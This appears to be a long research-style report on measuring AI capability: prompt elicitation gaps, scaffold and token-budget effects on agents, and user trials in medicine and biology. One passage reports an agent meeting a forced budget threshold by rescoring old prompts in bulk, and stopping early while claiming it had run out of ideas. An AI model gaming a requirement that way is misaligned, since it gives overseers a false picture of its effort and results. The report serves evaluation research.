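Solved examples help newer models less with reasoning and with producing answers in a familiar form. In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), examples of a classical Arabic literary form raised GPT-4o's quality score by 0.54 but made little difference to the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

When a task is new, examples still give the model information it can't get any other way. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models track positions in a made-up network of fruit names. With reasoning off, GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% once the prompt contained 32 examples. A good description can partly replace examples. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), a specific task description helped both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol as much as roughly ten examples with reasoning on.

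The effect of examples also depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found that five examples with answers but no working lowered the average requested score by 5.7 points but raised the forced score by 2.9. The examples led the models to stop showing their working, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%.

This doesn't show that elicitation as a whole matters less. Evaluators now get the gain from reasoning largely through a model setting instead of the prompt, and the software around a model, called a scaffold, can affect its score more than either the prompt or the setting. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored about 23 in one scaffold and 46 in another.

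### When an old gap can be reused

An evaluator can reuse an old gap measurement only if the model version, its reasoning setting, both prompts, the marking rule and the kind of task are all unchanged. A new model therefore needs a new measurement, but it doesn't always need new tuning, and a few quick checks show how much work is needed.

1. Run the old basic prompt on about 50 tasks and compare the length of the replies with the old model's, counting any hidden reasoning. If only the new model reasons unasked, the part of the gap that came from asking for reasoning has probably gone. On maths problems, Ariel and colleagues found that 50 questions were enough to estimate the share of long answers.

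2. Score the old basic prompt and the old tuned prompt on the same held-out tasks with the new model. If the prompts lead to different results on 15% of tasks, about 180 tasks are enough to reliably detect a gap of 8 points.

3. If the tuned prompt still wins, treat the difference as a minimum, because a prompt tuned for the new model might do better. If the difference has vanished, tune again before reporting that the new model has no gap, since the old prompt may simply not suit it.

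For the chemistry team, asking for reasoning raised the validation score by 7 points, and the reminder to convert units raised it by another 4. A successor that reasons unasked would probably get the 7 points with the basic prompt. The team would have to test whether it still needs the reminder. The old model's gap can help the team decide how much time to set aside for tuning, but they should not add it to the new model's basic-prompt score to predict its tuned score.

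## Separating the prompt from tools and computing budget in agents

An agent works on a task in many steps. At each step, the model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The prompt is one of many things that affect an agent's score, and people who improve agents usually change several of them at once. To measure how much of a gain comes from the prompt, an evaluator has to change only the prompt, preferably under more than one set of conditions.

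### What there is to tune

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs that a scaffold does: turning the results of actions into text, choosing what the model sees at each step, controlling when to retry or stop, carrying out actions, keeping notes and enforcing limits. Developers can change how the scaffold does any of these without changing the task instructions.

Much of the scaffold is also text that the model reads, such as tool descriptions, error messages, summaries of earlier steps and standing instructions from the scaffold's developer. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) gave seven scaffolds the same task prompt but did not change each one's hidden instructions and tool descriptions, because they regarded these as part of the scaffold. Another evaluator might count them as part of the prompt, so a report on an agent's elicitation gap should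 list which text changed.

A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data source. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the scoring program checked the form of the submission instead of its contents. When the models had to do this work themselves and the researchers scored the records against the correct ones, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Changing only the scoring left all the models tied. A better prompt could hardly have raised the score in the original scaffold.

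### Adding and removing parts

One way to divide up a gain is to add parts to a plain agent one at a time, as *LUDIUS* (2026) does with GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots. The average success rate was 46.2% with a minimal scaffold. It rose to 67.0% with a better set of tools, then to 77.4% with memory retrieval and 79.5% with better context management. Much of the first gain came from fixing a simple problem with the minimal scaffold, where the model often wrote the robot's reply as plain text instead of calling the tool that makes the robot speak.

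Each component's share of the gain depends on the order in which the components were added. Text management came last and added only 2.1 points on average, but it might have added more if it had come before the memory system. Its effect also varied widely, raising the success rate by 9.0 points in one simulated household and lowering it by 2.6 in another.

The other way is an ablation, which removes one part of the finished agent at a time. *Harness^2* (2026) reports that an improved scaffold raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on office, web and programming tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the prompt-related changes lowered the score the least, by 1.5 points, compared with 3.7 for saved scripts and 5.3 for written skills.

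These three losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the total gain of 8.4. Some of the excess may be due to chance, and some to parts that depend on each other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a search tool that helps only when another program shortens its results. Removing either part loses the whole benefit, so an evaluator who adds the two losses counts that benefit twice.

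In both designs, the model, tasks, computing budget and marking must stay the same. Keeping the budget equal is tricky because a longer prompt uses more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at every step. Under a fixed token limit, the agent with the longer prompt can therefore take fewer steps.

### METR's GPT-4 experiment

In 2024, METR ran an early experiment with GPT-4 to measure how much elicitation adds to an agent's performance. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including repairing servers, building small websites, estimating unknown quantities and answering science questions using the web. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

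| Model and scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's own training, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training, which taught GPT-4 to follow instructions and use tools, made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

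METR did that work in three stages. It first switched to OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools. It then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, made the scaffold more reliable and revised the prompt. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, pick the best. The second stage changed the prompt and the tools together, and the third roughly doubled the tokens used per step, so the prompt's share of the 8 points is unknown.

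The total gain may be too high because of how METR chose the tasks. It looked for tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents and kept some groups of tasks only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one. This tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. The raw model's 5% is probably too low, because METR spent little time prompting it.

METR gives other reasons why the measured gain may be an underestimate. It left out many obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations, and it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed only limited kinds of training. The tasks were also close to what OpenAI had already trained the model for, so dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement. This mattered because METR wanted the results to inform safety margins.

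Two ready-made scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold when using the same model. An evaluator who uses a popular scaffold as the baseline may therefore measure a large elicitation gap because that scaffold performs poorly.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

An agent can fail a task because it lacks an ability or because of a problem that someone could fix in ten minutes. METR therefore asks evaluators to read the failed runs and sort the causes into three kinds. A spurious failure has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for that task, but the fix may make the agent worse at others.

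| Kind | Example | Treatment in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the end of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but count any failures in the final test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and count the failures that remain |

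Spurious failures tend to repeat in the same direction. For example, a short instruction may correct an agent that always assumes a human will finish the job. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take has a real weakness. METR similarly considers a failure spurious if the agent lacked knowledge that one note added to every task's prompt would supply, such as the current date or how a tool works, but real if each task would need its own hint.

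Rerunning a task after a spurious failure shows whether the agent can do the rest of it, whereas counting the run as a success assumes that it can. METR also allows evaluators to stop working on the practice tasks if they have dealt with the five main causes of failure and new ones keep appearing.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* reports a recent example of a spurious failure. GLM 5.1, an open model, attempted 350 real software problems in a scaffold called OpenClaw. When the model had to write out its changes in a strict format, it solved 19.3% of the problems, and 69.1% of its submissions could not be applied to the code. When it could edit the files directly and a program collected the changes, it solved 71.2%. Zheng and colleagues point out that small errors in line numbers or spacing were enough to ruin a submission. Careful formatting instructions in the prompt might have recovered some of the 52-point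 difference, and the gain would have looked like an improvement in programming ability.

### One model in several scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds on assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting. Another gave the model separate turns as planner, actor and rater, and the third had it write a plan before it started. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

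Starace calculated the 28-point gap without the runs that crashed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service and the test software exchanged data. Counting those runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. Both of the other scaffolds clearly beat it with Opus, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier tasks, where the gap was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5 and 3 points for Opus. On the harder tasks, the gap was 26 points for Haiku and 28 for Opus. This is further evidence that elicitation can still matter for strong models when the tasks are hard enough.

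Zheng and colleagues kept the task prompt and time limit the same across scaffolds, and found that the effect varied by model.

| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 points |

In a smaller comparison, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.0. These results depend on which models and scaffolds were compared. Including a very weak model, for example, would have made the choice of model look more important.

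Other evidence suggests that a good simple scaffold can be enough. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with two commercial programming agents that have much more elaborate prompts. It measured time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than a simple loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, practically a tie. With GPT-5, Codex did better than METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

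These products are designed for a person to check in on the work, but METR's tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering to do more if the user wanted. Instructions that suit one setting may be useless or harmful in another. Because METR changed the whole scaffold, not only the prompt, the results don't show whether the longer prompts themselves helped.

Similar scores can also come from different behaviour. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 reproduced the results of scientific papers. In Claude Code, it took 41% of its answers from the printed output of the papers' code and 3% from figures. In another scaffold, it took 21% from printed output and 31% from figures. Prompt advice on reading figures would matter much more in the second scaffold.

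Testing on more tasks does not solve this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each one ranks models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a single benchmark is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(match) / n)

where V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(match) is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. For most purposes, an evaluator who has measured a prompt's effect in one scaffold should likewise repeat it in a second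 scaffold before adding more tasks.

### Larger budgets

A larger inference budget lets an agent take more steps, recover from mistakes and try again. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of how much this matters on computer security tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10.

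Success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points:

S(B) = S(B₀) + k × log₂(B / B₀)

Here B₀ is the starting budget, B the larger one and k the gain per doubling. If k were 3 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, or 4.3 doublings, would add 13 points. Two teams with the same prompt and different budgets could easily mistake those 13 points for the effect of better prompting. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a score cannot pass 100%.

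*More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, shows that larger token budgets lengthen models' time horizons. The horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

The gains are smaller in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the computing budgets typically used in published tests with larger ones, keeping the scaffold and prompts the same.

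| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

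The gains on the two software benchmarks were small, but the budgets were already large and less than doubled. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

The scoring was generous. A model could submit many answers, and on every benchmark except HealthBench, an attempt succeeded if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised the gain from 8.3 points to 15.5. People solving real problems often have no such feedback.

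The same increase can also help one model much more than another. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning setting from low to high improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, its time horizon barely changed.

### Using more of a budget and using it better

Raising the limit does not help an agent that stops before reaching it. In June 2026, researchers tested ways to make Claude Opus 4.6 use more of its budget and use it better. The agent had to write a prompt that made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produce poems matching the hidden preferences of a third language model, which acted as judge. The agent could learn these preferences only by having batches of poems scored, and each score used up part of a fixed allowance.

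The researchers added advice to the agent's prompt. They told it that the judge's tastes could be learned, that a nearly perfect solution existed and that a score of about 4 was far from the best. They also told it to keep testing different ideas. In addition, they changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh agent took over with a summary and all the saved files. Together, the advice and the handovers roughly doubled the final score at every budget tested.

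The separate tests show roughly how much of the improvement came from using more of the allowance and how much from using it better. The advice improved results without increasing the number of scores used, so its whole effect came from better use. With an allowance of 1,000 scores and GPT-5.5 as the agent, the part of the advice about learnability, used alone, raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. Handovers helped in both ways. With 10,000 scores available, agents normally left much of the allowance unused, and handovers got them to use more of it. With 1,000, agents already used nearly all of it, and handovers still improved the result.

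Simply forcing the agent to use more of its budget worked badly. When the final test opened only after the agent had used 95% of its budget, it rescored old prompts in large batches to reach that threshold. When the scaffold repeatedly prompted it to work harder, the agent usually said it had run out of ideas, with more than half of its budget left on average.

"Better use" here means better use of the judge's scores. The agent also used more tokens per score, about 1.3 times as many with the advice at the larger allowance and 2.4 times as many with the handovers at the smaller one. If the budget were measured in tokens, part of the gain would count as the result of using more of it. The advice also told the agent that a nearly perfect solution exists, which someone with a new problem rarely knows. The doubling is good evidence that agents can stop too early on this kind of task, but it does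 not show that general encouragement would double scores elsewhere.

### A two-by-two design

When two changes may affect each other, the evaluator should test the agent with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chemistry team builds an agent that searches databases and runs calculations. The team tests a basic and a tuned prompt, each with a small and a large computing budget, on the same 200 held-out tasks, and keeps the tools the same throughout.

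| | 200,000 tokens | 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 30% | 36% |
| Tuned prompt | 34% | 55% |

The elicitation gap from the prompt is 4 points with the small budget and 19 with the large one. The interaction is the difference between these gaps:

(55 − 36) − (34 − 30) = 15 points

The tuned prompt alone adds 4 points, and the larger budget alone adds 6. Together they add 25, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate gains. The team reads the runs and traces the extra gain to the tuned prompt's instruction to check the result by a second method, which takes more tokens than the small budget allows. With the basic prompt, the agent stops after its first answer and leaves most of the large budget unused.

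A team that tested only the top left and bottom right cells would report a gain of 25 points but could not tell how much came from the prompt and how much from the budget. If it improved the prompt first and then raised the budget, it would credit 4 points to the prompt and 21 to the budget. In the opposite order, it would credit 19 to the prompt and 6 to the budget. Averaging the two orders gives 11.5 points for the prompt and 13.5 for the budget, which is a fair way to divide the total if a single split is needed. The four scores are more useful, because readers can look up the budget closest to their own.

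The interaction can also be negative. A prompt that tells the agent which database to search helps most when the token budget is small, because an agent with a large budget would find the right database anyway by trying them all.

To calculate the uncertainty, the team computes the interaction for each task, using 1 for success and 0 for failure, and divides the standard deviation of the 200 results by √200. With a standard deviation of 0.71, the standard error is 5 points and the 95% interval is about 5 to 25 points. If the four scores are about equally noisy and equally correlated, measuring an interaction takes twice as many tasks as measuring a single gap with the same precision. The team should also report which budget it used for tuning, because a prompt tuned with 2 million tokens may suit that budget, and one tuned with 200,000 might have gained more than 4 points at the smaller budget.

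Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. A small open model had to repair 136 faulty Python programs, four times each, with or without a strict limit of 1,532 tokens. The prompt either included an extra sentence stating the token budget or left it out.

| Extra sentence | No strict limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 53.5% |
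| States the budget | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| Unrelated remark | Not tested | 60.7% |

The sentence about the budget raised the score by 3.0 points without the limit and 4.4 with it, so there was little sign that the two interacted. The limit lowered the score by about 20 points. An evaluator might conclude from these four results that telling an agent its budget helps a little.

The unrelated remark that the task was one of a batch of automated tests still raised the score by 7.2 points (95% interval 4.0 to 10.5). Stating the budget raised it no more than that, so the information about the budget probably had no benefit of its own. Larger models may be less affected by a stray sentence, but the control is easy to add. To credit a gain to the information in an instruction, an evaluator should compare the instruction with an unrelated sentence of similar length as well as with no added sentence.

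## Estimating what typical users get

Using the basic-prompt score to estimate what ordinary people get from a model assumes that they describe their tasks fully and use the replies well. In studies with real users, this estimate has been as much as 60 points too high and occasionally too low.

### Four measurements

Testing the assumption takes four scores on the same tasks, with the same marking rule. The tuned score S(e) and the basic-prompt score S(basic) come from the model alone. S(with) is the score of people who do the tasks with the model's help, and S(without) is the score of similar people who do them without it. Three differences between these scores have names:

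elicitation gap = S(e) − S(basic)

user gap = S(basic) − S(with)

uplift = S(with) − S(without)

Suppose the chemistry team recruits students to answer its held-out questions (the students' scores are invented, like the team's).

| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Model alone, tuned prompt | 78% |
| Model alone, basic prompt | 70% |
| Students with the model | 55% |
| Students without the model | 35% |

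The elicitation gap is 8 points, the user gap is 15 and the uplift is 20. The user gap and the uplift always add up to the model's lead over unaided people, here 35 points. When that lead is large, people can therefore improve a lot by using the model and still score well below it.

The students scored 23 points below the tuned score, but giving them the tuned prompt would not necessarily raise their score by the 8 points it added to the model's. Other instructions might help them more. For example, telling the model to ask for missing details could help students who leave them out, even if it doesn't improve answers to complete questions.

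*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in human performance due to AI access. The change can be negative, and its size depends on which tools the comparison group is allowed to use, since people with a search engine usually have less room to improve than people with no tools.

### The same questions with and without users

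Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested the assumption in *ChatBench*. They collected answers to 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B alone, from people alone, and from people chatting with one of the models. People in the chat group had to send at least one message about each question but could otherwise use the model as they liked.

The researchers compared the users' accuracy with the models' accuracy under two direct prompts. With a common benchmark prompt, which included five solved examples and an instruction to reply with a single letter, the models' accuracy differed from the users' by 21 points on average. With only the question and the options, it differed by 10 points. A basic prompt therefore estimates users' accuracy better than a typical benchmark prompt does, but an error of 10 points is still larger than many elicitation gaps.

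The basic prompt was also a poor guide to which questions users would get right. The model's accuracy on each question correlated with users' accuracy at about 0.45. If users had got the same results as the model alone, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even allowing for the small number of users per question.

The difference between the two models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models were tested without users, but by only 9 when people went straight to the model and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues found that the lead shrank partly because users often described the question less clearly than the direct prompt did, which lowered the stronger model's score. Users also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped the weaker model more because it made more of them.

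The user gap can be negative. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the data from 667 of the participants. People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people with GPT-4o did better than either. The estimated uplift was 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. On the maths questions, however, Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o with the plain prompt outscored the people using it. Whether the user gap is positive or negative can therefore depend on the subject, and probably also on the choice of direct prompt.

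An average also hides large differences between users. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how well each person solved problems alone and with a model. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill with the model could not be predicted from their skill alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the model knew got better answers from it, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves. A sample of users unusually experienced with models could therefore make a model look more helpful than it is for most people, even if their knowledge of the subject is average.

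### Medical advice for the public

A much larger user gap appeared in a medical trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having symptoms at home, such as a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

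The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and the same questions in a basic prompt with no solved examples.

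| | Model alone | People with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The user gap was therefore at least 60 points for naming a condition and 12 for choosing what to do. People with a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group did, so the uplift from having a model was around −13 points.

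The scoring may explain part of the 60-point gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that list more conditions. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that receives the question directly may well name more. The question about which course of action to take allowed only one answer, so this doesn't affect the 12-point gap.

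The participants were also role-playing. Someone who is really ill may describe the symptoms better than someone who has read about them, or worse because of pain or worry.

### How the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when they received the whole scenario. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points in the conversations, and by another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer.

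Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the symptoms of gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. The models also made mistakes. Some replies focused on a minor detail, and one recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

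Omitting a small detail could greatly change a model's advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

People then had trouble choosing from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 39% were correct, so they chose hardly better than at random. A tuned prompt that only makes the model more accurate on complete scenarios would fix neither problem.

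Ordinary medical benchmarks didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer to the matching scenario.

### Large uplift with a large user gap

In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio reported much better results for novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. One group could use the web, and the other could also use several leading models of mid-2025.

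Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the shorter questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks, each person working in only one condition.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is about 3.4 times as high. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The uplift was larger on some tests, and novices with models beat the experts' average on three of the four tests that experts also took.

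The models alone often scored even higher than novices using them. On one test, novices with models scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. On another, the scores were 42% and 61%. The models had only plain prompts without solved examples, so tuning might have widened these gaps.

The results are compatible because uplift is measured against the novices' scores without help, while the user gap is measured against the models' scores alone. The novices began far below the models, so they could improve several times over without catching up. But a large uplift can also occur without a large user gap. On a third test, the models' help raised novices' scores from 10% to 41%, and the models alone averaged about 41%.

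One likely cause of the user gap is that participants trusted the models too little. Most tried to check the models' answers, and those who relied on the models more tended to do better. Relying on the model makes sense on questions where it is usually right and the novice usually wrong, but could do harm on tasks where the model is less reliable.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. The novices could search the web and compare several models, while each model tested alone had only the question. A few participants also found the test's questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early. The difference in scores may therefore be a poor measure of what people add to a model's own abilities.

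Only ten people answered the shorter questions, so the results could also depend heavily on who they were. Some participants in the two groups had experience testing models or writing prompts, which makes them poor examples of typical users.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models also help novices with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use the web alone or the web plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked on five practical tasks without human guidance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which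 group each participant was in.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not significant (P = 0.759). The groups also did not differ significantly on any single task, though the people with models had higher success rates on four of the five.

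This is only weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the web group and 40% of the model group would finish. With so few finishers in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial. It suggested that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes moderate harm as well as a substantial benefit. People with models also tended to get further through each task's steps.

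The trial measured uplift but could not measure a user gap, because a language model can't do laboratory work alone and so has no direct score. Its written answers to questions about the work can't substitute for that score. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does.

People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the one task for which the researchers could analyse this relationship. The researchers suggest that participants may not have known how to get the most out of the models, despite the course. If so, better prompting might have increased the uplift, but the trial did not compare different amounts of training.

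### Replaying people's prompts

User trials are slow, and a new model may come out before the results do. Researchers can reuse the prompts people wrote for the old model by sending them unchanged to the new one. Jahani, Manning and colleagues did this with two older image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025, first released in 2024). The paper shows how to measure how much of the gain comes from a better model and how much comes from users rewriting their prompts.

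In December 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of the two models or to a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically. Each person tried to recreate a picture in at least ten attempts, and a program measured how similar each result was to the original. Afterwards, the researchers ran the prompts from the DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 groups on both models. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average similarity. The total gain from the upgrade then splits into two parts:

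Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

The total gain was 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Running the old prompts on the new model accounted for 0.0084 of it (51%), and the prompts that people wrote while using the new model added 0.0079 (about 49%, allowing for rounding).

The split of the gain between model and prompts depends on which is changed first, as with prompts and budgets in agents. On the old model, the new prompts raised similarity by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. If the prompts were changed first, they would therefore account for 12% of the total gain and the model for 88%. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first, which matches what happens in an upgrade, when people try their old prompts on the new model and then adapt.

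People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, apparently because they noticed that the model could follow more detail. Having GPT-4 rewrite their prompts erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, often by adding details that were not in the target picture. So a prompt that generally improves results can make them worse for a user with a particular aim.

Replay works well here because the image generators treated every prompt separately. In a conversation, each message after the first depends on the model's last reply. Someone who wrote "yes, since Tuesday" was answering a question that might not appear in a new model's reply. Researchers can safely replay first messages, but later ones may no longer make sense. Replay also doesn't show whether the person would have understood or followed the new model's reply.

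### Simulated users

Another way to avoid recruiting people is to have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o playing a patient who has no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with less than 35% for real people, and chose the right course of action 57% of the time.

The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. They also named the right condition in different scenarios than real people did, so subtracting a fixed number of points from the simulated scores would not have corrected them.

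Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop. Both groups dealt with the same AI agent. The simulated customers were more polite and cooperative, gave more information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people.

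The researchers combined measures of behaviour, task success and satisfaction into a score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a product tested only with simulated users may work less well for these groups than its developer expects.

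When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on new questions rose by 22 to 26 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The new questions were of the same kind as those in the training data, though, and the simulator might not do as well with patients or customers.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Likely errors |
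|---|---|---|
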